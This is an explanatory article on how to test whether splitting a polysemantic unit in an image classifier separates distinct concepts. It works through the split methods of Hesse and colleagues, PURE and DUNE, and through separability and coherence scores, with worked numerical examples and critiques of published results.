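# Checking whether a split neuron separates distinct concepts in vision models

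## What a neuron split is and what a check has to show

A neuron split replaces one unit of a neural network with several parts, each of which should respond to a single kind of visual content. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning research in which researchers try to explain a trained network by working out what its individual components compute. They would like to interpret an image classifier one unit at a time, but many units can't be interpreted this way because they respond strongly to things with no evident connection. Several methods now split such units. Whether a split has separated the concepts has to be checked separately, because a split can reproduce the original unit perfectly and still leave its concepts as mixed as before.

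### What a unit computes

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. (ImageNet-1k, the photograph collection behind most of the experiments on splitting, has 1,000 classes, "digital clock" and "cauliflower" among them.) Between the pixels and the scores lie layers of units. A unit multiplies each output of the layer before by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant, the bias:

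*a* = *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*q*ₙ + *b*

Here *q*ⱼ is the output of unit *j* in the previous layer. The weights and bias are fixed after training, while the *q* values change from image to image. Most networks then pass the result through a simple non-linear function, such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The output is the unit's activation on that image.

Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position in the image, so each channel of a convolutional layer produces a grid of values. To reduce this grid to a single activation, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, sum the values over the whole image, while other work takes the largest value. The choice somewhat affects what counts as a strong response, since a sum favours textures that fill the image and a maximum favours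 a single striking spot. Here, "unit" means either a single neuron or a channel reduced to one number in this way.

A concept is a kind of visual content that a person could name or recognise, such as a texture, an object part or an object. It is different from a class. Photographs labelled "digital clock" share glowing digits, but many presumably also show plastic casings and bedside tables, and a unit could respond to any of these.

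### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines polysemantic neurons as those that fire for many unrelated features. A monosemantic unit responds to only one feature. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes the standard example, a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Nobody has found a shared property that explains the combination. Hesse and colleagues found a channel that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. In all such cases, "unrelated" is an observer's judgement. A unit might track a single property that people have no word for, yet look polysemantic to anyone who examined the images that activate it most strongly.

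One explanation for the mixing is that concepts correspond to directions, meaning patterns of activation across a whole layer, and training need not align these directions with single units. In a layer of two units, for example, concept A might add 1 to both units, while concept B adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. The first unit then responds equally to A and B because its axis lines up with neither concept's direction. The layer still keeps the two concepts distinct, since half the sum of the activations recovers A exactly and half the difference recovers B.

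Superposition is the more troublesome explanation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for a network that represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose two units have to represent three concepts. The best arrangement spreads three directions evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart, so that each has an overlap of −½ with the other two. If only one concept is present, reading along its own direction gives 1 and reading along the other two gives −½, which a ReLU turns into zero, so nothing is lost. If two concepts are present together, each reads as ½, so interference halves the signal. The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only when concepts rarely occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this condition as sparsity, which keeps most potential collisions from happening at the same time. Two independent concepts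 that each appear in one image out of a hundred will appear together in one image out of ten thousand.

The evidence for this comes mostly from small models. *Toy Models of Superposition* used small ReLU networks and synthetic data. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) summarises its findings, reporting that sparser inputs led to more superposition and that there were distinct regimes in which superposition was either significant or completely absent. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a polysemantic network as a compressed version of a larger hypothetical network with one concept per neuron, and notes that research in this area often uses simplified models. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that random initialisation can produce polysemantic neurons even when neurons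 outnumber features. A polysemantic neuron is therefore not enough to show that its layer had fewer neurons than features.

Under both explanations, splitting a single unit may isolate only part of a concept. If a concept lies along a direction that runs through forty units, splitting one of them isolates that unit's share and leaves the other thirty-nine unchanged. A part that "stands for cauliflower" is then at best one of several places where the network represents cauliflowers.

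### Three ways of pulling concepts apart

Methods that split single units assume that when two concepts excite the same unit, they do so through different units in the previous layer. The contribution vector makes this measurable. For one unit and one image, it lists the products *w*ⱼ*q*ⱼ, which show how much each earlier unit added to the activation. If clocks and cauliflowers excite the unit through different earlier units, their contribution vectors point in different directions.

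A virtual split does not change the network. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) clusters the images that activate a unit most strongly by how much each earlier unit contributed to that activation, then assigns any new image to the nearest cluster. The parts are in effect labels for images, so there is no new unit to switch off.

An explicit split rewrites the network so that the parts become actual units in it. Hesse and colleagues do this for channels and pairs of classes, and *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) does it without class labels. In both methods, each part gets its own selection or share of the original weights, and the network recombines the parts to recover the original activation. One can then measure a part on any image, suppress it, or synthesise a picture that activates it.

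A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of a whole layer instead of splitting a single unit. It expresses them as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, which often has several times as many entries as the layer has units. Each entry is meant to correspond to one concept. This can recover directions that run across many units, but the rewritten layer only approximates the original, and Hesse and colleagues object that the method gives no understanding of individual neurons.

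### Three claims in one sentence

Saying that one part of a split neuron "stands for cauliflower" can mean that the part responds to cauliflowers and not to the other thing that excited the original neuron. It can also mean that a person looking through the images that excite the part would recognise one kind of content. Or it can mean that the rest of the network uses the part as a signal of cauliflower, so that turning the part off would change the network's output in a cauliflower-specific way. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

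A part of a split neuron might respond to cauliflowers and ignore clocks, but also respond to sheep and gravel. It distinguishes the two concepts being compared, but the images that activate it have no common subject. Another part's hundred strongest images might all show cauliflowers, while every clock activates it moderately. Anyone who looks only at the top images will miss the response to clocks. A part could also be selective and have coherent top images, yet make no difference to the classifier's output because later layers give the unit almost no weight.

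The claim about use is harder to state than the other two. In a virtual split, later layers don't receive the parts at all. In an explicit split that adds the parts back together, they receive only the total, as before, so the same activation has the same effect whichever part it came from. A check can still test whether raising or lowering one part by hand changes the output as one would expect from its supposed concept. *Zoom In* (2020), an early statement of the larger project, proposed to find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. A part that responds neatly to one concept but has no effect on later layers would be of little use in such an account.

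### Reproducing the unit and separating its concepts

Explicit splits can leave the network's output exactly as it was. This is attractive, but it isn't evidence that the split separated concepts, because the parts can together reproduce the original neuron's effect without differing in the concepts they represent.

A neuron can be split into two parts without separating the concepts it responds to. In the simplest example, each part gets half of every weight and half of the bias. Each part then computes ½*a* on every image, and the two add up to *a* exactly. The relative activation of a part (its activation divided by the original unit's on the same image) is 50% for clocks, cauliflowers and anything else that activates the unit. Both parts rank all images in the same order as the original unit, so their top images are the same mix of clocks and cauliflowers. Switching either part off weakens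 the response to both concepts equally.

Some invented numbers make the contrast plain. Let a unit have four inputs with weights (2, 1, 2, 1) and no bias. On a clock image the inputs are (3, 2, 0, 0), on a cauliflower image (0, 0, 3, 2), and the unit's activation is 8 both times. Here are three ways of dividing its weights between parts A and B:

| How the weights are divided | A on clock | B on clock | A on cauliflower | B on cauliflower |
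|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gets the first two, B the last two | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Each gets half of every weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A gets the first and third, B the second and fourth | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

In every division, the parts add up to 8 on both images, but only the top division separates clocks from cauliflowers. In the bottom one, each weight goes wholly to one part, and the parts have different relative activations, 75% and 25%. These proportions are the same for both concepts, so the parts carry no information about which concept is in the picture.

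In general, A can have the weights ½*w* + *v* and B the weights ½*w* − *v*, for any vector *v*. The *v* cancels in the sum, so the two parts together reproduce the unit exactly. If they share the bias equally, they differ on an image by 2*v*·*q*, and any separation between them comes from that term. Since infinitely many choices of *v* reproduce the unit exactly, exact reproduction is no reason to prefer one split over another.

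The methods in use can produce the empty split as a limiting case. The rule of Bağcı and colleagues gives a weight to one concept, or a group of them, only when the contributions clearly favour it, and otherwise divides the weight equally among all parts. If there are two parts and no weight has a clear winner, the result is the half-and-half split. Hesse and colleagues instead copy a weight with no clear winner into both parts and subtract the surplus through a third, residual channel. If this happened to every weight, both parts and the residual would be full copies of the original, and the total would again be right: *a* + *a* − *a* = *a*. The relative activations would then be 100% instead of 50%, but the concepts would be no better separated.

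Measurements on a real network show the same thing. Bağcı and colleagues randomly divided the weights of each unit in DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, and scored how similar each part's top images were, with 100 meaning identical. The random parts scored 35.7, the untouched units 36.2, and the parts from their own method 64.9. They also tried principal component analysis, which re-describes data along new axes. With as many axes as the layer has units, it recovers the layer perfectly, but it scored only 23.4, below the untouched units. Conversely, a matrix factorisation called Semi-NMF captured only 57% of the variance in the layer's activations but scored 51.2 for coherence. It also ranked first of twelve methods when three vision-language models judged whose top images belonged together.

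Exactness is still useful. If a split changes the network, its parts may describe a slightly different network rather than the original. An exact split rules that out, but it doesn't replace a test of the parts.

### Five kinds of evidence

Researchers have tested the parts in five ways. The first is to compare how strongly each part responds to images from two classes that excited the original unit. The second is to collect the images that excite a part most and judge, by eye or with a similarity score, whether they belong together. The third is to treat the part as a detector and count, over all images, how often it fires when the concept is present and when it is absent. The fourth is to intervene by changing the concept in the image or the part's activation, and observe the effect. The fifth is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the network's activations,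 and compare its predictions with the part's responses.

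## Comparing how each part responds to two classes

Hesse and colleagues judge a split by whether its parts respond to different classes. Suppose a unit that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers has been split into two parts. The split has worked for these two concepts if one part responds to clock images about as strongly as the original unit did while the other stays near zero, and the reverse holds for cauliflower images.

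The main argument for this test is that bad splits fail it. In a half-and-half split, each part responds at 50% of the original on both classes. Another bad split makes one part a full copy of the unit and gives the other no weights. The parts then respond at 100% and 0% on both clock and cauliflower images. The test needs both classes because this split would look successful on clock images alone. The test also covers ordinary images, so it measures moderate responses that a gallery of top images leaves out. The class labels come with the dataset, so nobody has to judge pictures by eye.

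### Finding a unit that two classes share

The method searches a trained classifier for channels that matter to more than one class. Hesse and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet. This layer has 2,048 channels. For each training image, they estimated how much each channel contributed to the score of the image's own class. To do this, they multiplied the channel's activation by the gradient (the rate at which the score changes with that activation) and added up the products over all positions in the image. Dividing a channel's contribution by the sum over all channels gives its relative attribution, or share of the class score.

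A channel counts as relevant to a class if its share exceeds 3% on more than 75% of the class's training images. That threshold is about 60 times the average share among 2,048 channels, which is about 0.05%. If no share were negative, at most 33 channels could pass it on any one image. Hesse and colleagues chose the 3% and 75% cutoffs by hand and note that other applications may need stricter or looser ones.

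Channels that are relevant to two or more classes are only candidates for splitting. A channel that matters for two breeds of dog may well respond to something the breeds have in common, in which case there is nothing to split. To check for this, Hesse and colleagues look one layer back. For each class, they average the channel's contribution vectors over the training images, then compare the two averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They call the channel polysemantic for those two classes if the cosine is below 0.5 (an angle of more than 60 degrees).

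Hesse and colleagues set the cosine cutoff at 0.5 after comparing cosines with a dictionary-based measure of how closely the class names are related. The test relies on the usual assumption that different concepts activate a unit through different earlier units, which isn't true of every polysemantic unit. The earlier channels may themselves be polysemantic, so two unrelated concepts could reach the unit through the same channels, produce a high cosine and be excluded from the analysis. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly apply to other forms of polysemanticity. Their results therefore describe units whose two concepts arrive through fairly separate channels, and rerouting should work best for these units.

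### Rerouting the weights

The split inserts a new layer just before the layer that contains the channel. The new layer copies all the channels of the old one except the polysemantic channel, which gives way to three new ones: part 1, part 2 and a residual channel. Each of the three starts with a full copy of the original channel's incoming weights, and Hesse and colleagues then delete some of them. If part 1 is meant for clocks, it loses its connection to earlier channel *i* whenever

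*ρ* · *m*ᵢ(cauliflower) > *m*ᵢ(clock)

Here *m*ᵢ is the average contribution of earlier channel *i* on images of the class in brackets, and *ρ* is a factor between 0 and 1 that an automatic search sets on the training images. With *ρ* = 0.5, part 1 loses its connection to an earlier channel only if that channel contributes more than twice as much on cauliflowers as on clocks. Part 2 loses connections by the same rule with the classes swapped. The residual keeps only the connections that both parts still have. The network adds the two parts and subtracts the residual.

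An invented example shows why the subtraction is necessary. Let a channel have three inputs and set *ρ* to 0.5. On clock images the inputs contribute 6, 1 and 2 on average, and on cauliflower images 1, 5 and 2. The cosine between these lists is about 0.43, so the channel counts as polysemantic. The first input goes to part 1 only and the second to part 2 only. Neither class clearly dominates the third, so both parts and the residual keep it. Now take a single clock image on which the three inputs contribute 8, −1 and 3:

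| | First input | Second input | Third input | Activation | Relative activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | −1 | 3 | 10 | 100% |
| Part 1 | 8 | removed | 3 | 11 | 110% |
| Part 2 | removed | −1 | 3 | 2 | 20% |
| Residual | removed | removed | 3 | 3 | 30% |

The two parts add up to 13 because both include the third input's contribution of 3. Subtracting the residual removes the extra copy and leaves 10.

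The general case works in the same way. Let *C*₁ be the total contribution of the inputs that only part 1 keeps, *C*₂ that of the inputs that only part 2 keeps, and *N* that of the inputs that both keep. Then

part 1 + part 2 − residual = (*C*₁ + *N*) + (*C*₂ + *N*) − *N* = *C*₁ + *C*₂ + *N* = original

A bias copied into all three channels cancels just as *N* does. If we divide everything by the original activation, the sum of the two parts' relative activations, minus the residual's, must equal 100% on every image.

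The identity depends on every input being in exactly one of the three groups. The deletion rule guarantees this when the average contributions are positive, but not when both are negative. Suppose an input contributes −1 on average for both classes. With *ρ* = 0.5, the inequality becomes −0.5 > −1, which is true whichever class comes first. The rule as printed would then delete the input from both parts and from the residual, so its contribution would be missing from the total. Hesse and colleagues state that the split leaves the network's output unaffected, but they do not discuss this case.

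Bağcı and colleagues, whose method divides shared weights between the parts, consider the residual a drawback because nobody can interpret that unit. On the clock image above, dividing the third input equally would give part 1 an activation of 8 + 1.5 = 9.5 and part 2 an activation of −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, which add up to 10 without a residual. The relative activations would be 95% and 5% instead of 110% and 20%, although both splits use the same inputs to separate the concepts. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

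### The results on ResNet-50

Hesse and colleagues first tried the method on channel 1660, which is relevant to "digital clock" and "cauliflower". Its cosine is 0.47, just under the threshold, so by their measure it is one of the less clear-cut cases. They made the split with training images and ran ImageNet's validation images of the two classes through the original and the rewritten network. For each class, they plotted the distribution of activations for the original channel and for each of the two parts. They smoothed these distributions with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at each measured value and adds the bumps up.

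On clock images, the curve for one part closely follows the curve for the original channel, while the other part is mostly inactive. On cauliflower images, the roles are reversed. These plots are the most informative evidence in the paper because they show the whole range of responses. If a sizeable group of cauliflower images had strongly excited the clock part, its curve would have shown a second bump. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so smoothing could easily hide two or three exceptions. Channel 1660 is also a single example chosen for illustration.

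In a broader test, Hesse and colleagues split all the channels in the layer that met their definition and measured each part's mean relative activation on validation images. The parts averaged 114% and 125% on their own classes, and −9% and −21% on the other class. The residual was very close to zero. They conclude that the method is effective, but describe their five-page workshop paper as a proof of concept.

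Each part responds much more strongly to its own class than to the other, by more than 120 percentage points. It is less clear that the parts "mimic" the original channel. Part 1 equals the original minus *C*₂ by the identity, so a relative activation of 114% means that the deleted inputs had, on average, reduced the channel's response to class 1 by 14% of its activation. Hesse and colleagues generously call 114% an almost exact match, and that description would fit 125% even less well.

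### Checking the percentages

The identity holds on every image, so it also holds for the averages, as long as all three averages cover the same images. The relative activations for each class should therefore add up to 100% after subtracting the residual, but in the published figures they do not.

There is also a discrepancy over which figure belongs where. In the table, −9% is the response of part 2 to class-1 images, and −21% is the response of part 1 to class-2 images. In the sentence that explains the table, the two figures are the other way round. The sums come out differently, but both are off:

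| Placement of the negative figures | Sum for class-1 images | Sum for class-2 images |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table | 114 − 9 = 105 | 125 − 21 = 104 |
| As in the sentence | 114 − 21 = 93 | 125 − 9 = 116 |

For the figures to balance, the residual would have to average 5% on class 1 and 4% on class 2 using the table's values, or −7% and 16% using the sentence's. Hesse and colleagues report it as 0% for both classes, and rounding to whole percentages could shift a sum by at most 1.5 points. The table comes closer to balancing, which is a mild reason to trust its placement over the sentence's, but the paper gives no results for individual channels that could be used to trace the difference.

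The main finding holds despite this error, because the gap between a part's responses to its own class and to the other class is far larger. However, differences of a few points in these figures are not meaningful. For example, it is unclear whether a part's average response to the wrong class is −9% or −21%.

The identity also limits how much evidence the table contains. When the residual is zero, the two parts' relative activations on a class must add up to 100%, so either one determines the other. If part 1 responds at 100% on clock images, part 2 must be at 0%, so the 0% is not independent evidence that the split worked. The four main percentages therefore amount to two findings, one for each class.

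### Where the ratio misleads

Relative activation divides the part's activation by the original unit's, so it becomes unstable when the unit's activation is small. Suppose the clock part has an activation of 0.5 on each of three cauliflower images, while the original unit has activations of 10, 10 and 0.5. The ratios are 5%, 5% and 100%, and their mean is 37%, even though the part responded equally to all three images. Dividing the part's total activation by the unit's total gives 7%. If the unit's activation on the third image were −0.5 instead, that image's ratio would be −100% and the mean would be −30%.

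To avoid this, Hesse and colleagues exclude images where the channel's share of the class score is 0.03 or less. They argue that the ratio is meaningless when an image lacks the channel's concept, as a photograph of a digital clock with a dark display might. They say at least 75% of the images remain. The relevance test guarantees this only for the training images they ran it on, though the proportion may well be similar for validation images.

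The exclusion removes some informative images along with the meaningless ones, because a unit can be nearly inactive when its parts cancel. If part 1 has an activation of 6, part 2 has −5 and the residual is 0, the original activation is only 1, and the image may well fall below the cut-off. The cancellation makes no difference to later layers, which receive only the total, but the test then leaves out an image that would help show what part 1 responds to. The test also leaves out the other 998 ImageNet classes, so a part could pass and still respond to many of them.

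A part that averages −21% on the other class still responds to it, typically lowering the total by about a fifth of the unit's activation. Such a part can still separate the two concepts well, since one raises its activation and the other lowers it. A signed mean can also hide strong responses, because positive and negative values cancel. If the clock part responds at +60% on half of the cauliflower images and at −80% on the rest, its mean is −10%, while the average size of its response is 70%. Hesse and colleagues report only signed means in this test.

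The same reservation applies to the residual. Hesse and colleagues infer from its near-zero mean that it carries very little information and may not need its own explanation, but positive and negative contributions could also cancel to produce that mean. The residual keeps the connections shared by the two parts, and these may matter, at least in channel 1660. When Hesse and colleagues synthesised an image to excite that channel's clock part, faint cauliflower patterns remained, and they suggested that the shared connections might be responsible.

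The published means also combine different channels. If the response to the other class were −20% in nine channels out of ten and +80% in the tenth, the average would be −10%, and the failed split in that channel would not show. Hesse and colleagues do not report how many channels they tested or how widely the results varied, and they show density plots only for channel 1660.

### Comparing whole distributions

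Even if all activations are positive and no denominator is small, the mean activations on two classes don't show how much the individual activations overlap. Consider two parts, both with a mean activation of 10 on clocks and 2 on cauliflowers. The first has an activation of exactly 10 on every clock and 2 on every cauliflower, so its activation is enough to tell the two classes apart. The second has an activation of 18 on half of the clocks, 2 on the other half, and 2 on every cauliflower, so half of the clocks are indistinguishable from cauliflowers by its activation.

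The same thing happens with smoother distributions. Suppose the activations follow bell curves with means of 10 and 2, and the images are sorted by whether their activation is above or below 6. With a standard deviation of 1, about 3 images in 100,000 end up on the wrong side. With a standard deviation of 8, about 31% do.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) propose a measure for this problem in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They studied language models, where the concepts were categories such as parts of speech or news topics. They began with a cruder measure, taking the 80 neurons with the highest mean activation for each concept and counting how many the concepts shared. For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% in the language model Gemma-2-2B and about 18% in a sparse autoencoder with roughly 16,000 entries. This count treats all shared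 neurons as equally mixed, but plots of the activations showed that some shared neurons had almost identical distributions for different concepts, while others had clearly separate ones.

Their measure is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let *f*₁, …, *f*ₖ be the distributions of a neuron's activation for *k* concepts, and let *M* be their average, which is the distribution one gets by pooling the concepts in equal proportions. *H* stands for entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a value from a distribution is. Then

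JSD = *H*(*M*) − (*H*(*f*₁) + … + *H*(*f*ₖ)) / *k*

*D* = √(JSD / log₂ *k*)

*D* is 0 when all the distributions are identical, because pooling them adds no unpredictability. It is 1 when none of them overlap, because JSD then reaches its maximum of log₂ *k*.

For the first part above, the pooled activations are 10 or 2 with equal probability, so their entropy is 1 bit. Within each class the entropy is 0, so JSD is 1. For the second part, the pooled activations are 2 with probability ¾ and 18 with probability ¼, so their entropy is 0.81 bits. The activations for clocks have 1 bit of entropy and those for cauliflowers have none, which averages to 0.5, so JSD is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31.

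| | Mean on clocks | Mean on cauliflowers | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part (10 on every clock) | 10 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Second part (18 on half the clocks, 2 on the rest) | 10 | 2 | 0.56 |

To score a whole layer, Fereidouni and colleagues average *D* over its neurons. Across five text datasets, Gemma-2-2B's own neurons scored between 0.31 and 0.41. The autoencoder with about 16,000 entries scored between 0.43 and 0.65, and one with about 65,000 entries scored higher on every dataset, between 0.45 and 0.71. Some of the increase may come from the convention that a neuron whose activations all come from a single concept automatically scores 1. Sparse autoencoder entries are inactive on most inputs, so they are presumably more likely than ordinary neurons to meet that condition.

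There is some evidence that the score measures something useful. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to suppress one concept at a time by damping activations, and measured how much more accuracy the model lost on that concept than on the others. Losses were more selective where separability was higher, with a correlation of 0.77 when they damped activations partially and 0.66 when they switched neurons off completely. But both correlations pool ordinary neurons with autoencoder entries, so they may partly reflect other differences between the two kinds of unit.

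Using *D* to test a split would require comparing each part's score with the original unit's on the same images, because a unit can score 1 before it is split if clocks always excite it more than cauliflowers do. Halving all activations leaves *D* unchanged, so the parts of a half-and-half split would score the same as the original, and the lack of improvement would show that the split had separated nothing.

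However, a part can score high and still respond strongly to the other class. A part with an activation of 10 on every clock and 9 on every cauliflower scores 1, the same as a part with activations of 10 and 0. Fereidouni and colleagues accept a neuron as monosemantic if its responses to different concepts occupy separate ranges. Hesse and colleagues' criterion is stricter on this point because it requires a near-zero response to the second class. Relative activation measures the size of that response and *D* measures the overlap, so a thorough two-class test would report both.

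The distributions also have to be estimated from a limited number of images. Fereidouni and colleagues use histograms and note that more bins make the estimate more accurate but take longer to compute. With few images, a more serious problem is that narrow bins may hold at most one image each. Two sets of activations from the same distribution would then share no bins, and *D* would be 1 even though the sets are not separated. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the bins would have to be wide enough for each to hold several images of the same class.

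## Judging whether the images that excite a part belong together

A two-class test doesn't measure how a part responds to any other class. An alternative is to search a whole dataset for the images that activate the part most strongly, then check whether they belong together using a method that played no role in the split. This can be a person's judgment, a similarity score or the answer of a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text.

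There is a strong case for testing splits this way. If a part's strongest images have nothing in common, it is hard to see how any other result could show that the part is monosemantic. The test doesn't require choosing concepts in advance, so it can detect net-like patterns or elliptical shapes as easily as cauliflowers. It also works on networks such as DINOv2, which learned from images without class labels, and an automatic judge can handle thousands of parts. The test also gives no advantage to the half-and-half split.

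### Sorting the images into groups

Judging a unit's parts first requires defining them. Three methods do this by sorting the images that excite the unit most into groups, one for each supposed concept, but they compare the images differently.

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, compare images by the activations of the whole layer. They studied a 2,048-channel layer near the end of Inception V3, a convolutional network, using 130 random images from each ImageNet class. For each channel, they took the 100 images with the highest average activation and measured the distances between the images' activation vectors, which have one number per channel. They chose the number of groups with agglomerative clustering, which starts with every image on its own and merges the closest groups until the remaining ones are too far apart.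 They then assigned images to groups with k-means clustering, which places each image with the nearest of a set number of centres. After discarding outliers and groups of fewer than five images, they averaged the activation vectors in each group and scaled the average to length 1 to get what they call a concept vector.

Neuron 35 responds to apples and to sports scenes, and a net-like pattern dominates three of its top images. Those three images were too few to form a group, so the method returned one vector for apples and one for sports. Cleaning left only 52 of the 100 images, so nearly half of the neuron's strongest images belong to neither group.

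A concept vector is a direction across all 2,048 channels, and its top images are those whose activation vectors extend furthest along it. If these images all show apples, the layer has a direction for apples. But the other 2,047 channels also contribute to that result, so it isn't evidence that neuron 35's own response has been split.

Dreyer and colleagues object that a layer's activations reflect everything in the image. For example, they found a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its top images also contain aeroplanes or boats, which alter the layer's activations without exciting the neuron. Dreyer and colleagues therefore cluster contribution vectors, which are specific to the neuron. They did this for the 100 images that most excite each neuron in the second-to-last layer of three ResNets, usually dividing them into two groups.

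Bağcı and colleagues also cluster contribution vectors, but on far more data. DINOv2 processes an image as a grid of patches, and they sampled two patches from every ImageNet training image, about 2.6 million in total. For each unit, they took the 400,000 patches with the highest activations, about a sixth of the sample. They scaled each patch's contribution vector to length 1, so that only its pattern mattered, and then clustered the vectors with HDBSCAN. This algorithm groups densely packed points, leaves out isolated ones and doesn't need the number of groups set in advance. In one run, it found several groups for 673 of the layer's 768 units.

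The groups then determine how to divide the unit's weights. Let *r*(*c*) be the entry for one earlier unit in the average contribution vector of group *c*. A set *S* of groups wins that earlier unit if

*ρ* · (smallest |*r*(*c*)| in *S*) > (largest |*r*(*c*)| outside *S*)

where *ρ* is a number between 0 and 1. The smallest winning set shares the weight equally among its parts. If no set wins, all parts share it equally.

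Suppose a unit has groups for clocks, cauliflowers and gravel, with entries of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and *ρ* is 0.5. The clock part doesn't get all the weight, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 is less than 0.5. It shares the weight equally with the cauliflower part, and the gravel part gets none, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 is more than 0.1. If *ρ* were 0.9, the clock part would get all the weight, because 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 is more than 0.5. Bağcı and colleagues try 20 values of *ρ* for each unit and keep the one that makes each part respond most strongly to its own group relative to the other parts.

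The parts sum exactly to the original unit for any value of *ρ*, even when an input's average contributions are all negative. The rule as printed by Hesse and colleagues fails in that case.

### Measuring how alike the images are

An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes for an image, and similar images should have similar embeddings. Dreyer and colleagues use the embeddings of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. They crop each top image to the region that excited the neuron, compute the distance between the embeddings of every two crops, and take two averages:

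within = average distance between crops in the same group

between = average distance between crops in different groups

A good split has a low "within" distance and a high "between" distance. Suppose two clocks are 0.3 apart, two cauliflowers are 0.3 apart, and every clock is 0.8 from every cauliflower. Sorting them correctly gives 0.3 within and 0.8 between. Putting one clock and one cauliflower in each group gives 0.8 within and 0.55 between.

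On all three ResNets, and with two to five groups per neuron, Dreyer and colleagues found that clustering contribution vectors separated the crops better than clustering activations. It did almost as well as clustering DINOv2 embeddings of the crops, which they treat as an ideal visual separation. The comparison may slightly favour contribution vectors, because the method that chose the crops also traces what excited the neuron, but it is still sensible to show a judge the region that excited the neuron.

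The measure of Dreyer and colleagues needs at least two groups. The MonoSemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues proposed in 2025 for sparse autoencoders, rates a single part. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, describe it as a weighted mean of the cosine similarities between image embeddings from a separate encoder. Written as a sum over all pairs of images *i* and *j*, such a mean is

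score = Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ) / Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ

Here *e*ᵢ is the embedding of image *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the part's activation on that image, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Take a part with weights of 1 and 0.8 on two clocks and 0.5 on a cauliflower:

| Pair | Product of weights | Cosine | Product × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock 1, clock 2 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Clock 1, cauliflower | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
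| Clock 2, cauliflower | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.70 | | 0.86 |

The score is 0.86 / 1.70 = 0.51. If a split reduces the cauliflower's weight to 0.1, the score rises to 0.76. Halving all three weights leaves the score at 0.51.

Bağcı and colleagues use the same formula for their coherence score, but they include only the 100 images that activate a part most strongly, and they take the embeddings from the network under study, at the patch where the part is most active. The score rose from 36.2 for DINOv2's original units to 64.9 for the parts. The best sparse autoencoder, which chooses its dictionary entries by matching pursuit, scored 56.9.

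The coherence score may be too low for parts that respond to narrow concepts. Bağcı and colleagues take the top 100 images from ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images per class. If a part responds only to cauliflowers, and cauliflowers rarely appear in photographs of other classes, about half of its top 100 will be images that it barely responds to. Weighting by activation reduces this problem but may not remove it.

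### A score that needs no separate encoder

Embedding scores depend on which encoder supplies the embeddings. Filus and Pokuciński measured the average cosine similarity between images in Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes, and found 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another vision-language model) and 0.07 for DINOv3. Even two arbitrary photographs are therefore fairly similar in CLIP's embedding. MonoSemanticity scores followed the same order, highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3, whichever model the autoencoder came from. A score of 0.5 that is impressive with one encoder could therefore be meaningless with another.

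Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that uses only the autoencoder's own entries. They count an entry as "on" for an image if its activation exceeds its average on the training data. Each image then has a set *B* of entries that are on, and the overlap between two images is

overlap = |*B*ᵢ ∩ *B*ⱼ| / (|*B*ᵢ ∩ *B*ⱼ| + *α*|*B*ᵢ \ *B*ⱼ| + *β*|*B*ⱼ \ *B*ᵢ|)

The numerator counts the entries that are on for both images, and the other two terms in the denominator count those that are on for only one of them. The formula comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's theory of similarity. The paper sets *α* and *β* to 1, so if one image has the entries "digits", "plastic" and "table" on and another has "digits", "plastic" and "window", the overlap is 2 / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. An entry's Tversky Monosemanticity Score is the average overlap between images for which it is on, estimated from up to 1,000 random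 pairs.

The idea is that images with the same concept tend to share other content. An entry for bird wings will mostly be on alongside entries for beaks and feathers, whereas a polysemantic entry will be on alongside a wider variety of entries. This seems reasonable for bird wings but less so for stripes, which appear on zebras, shirts and road crossings. An entry that responds only to stripes could therefore get a low score.

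The number of active entries also affects the score. The entry being rated is always on for both images, so it counts as shared. If each image has 10 entries on, the overlap is at least 1/19, or about 0.05. With 64 entries on, the minimum is 1/127, or about 0.008. A minimum of 0.05 matters when the average score in one of Filus and Pokuciński's autoencoders was 0.084. They found higher scores in autoencoders that allow only 10 active entries, and the higher minimum may explain part of the difference.

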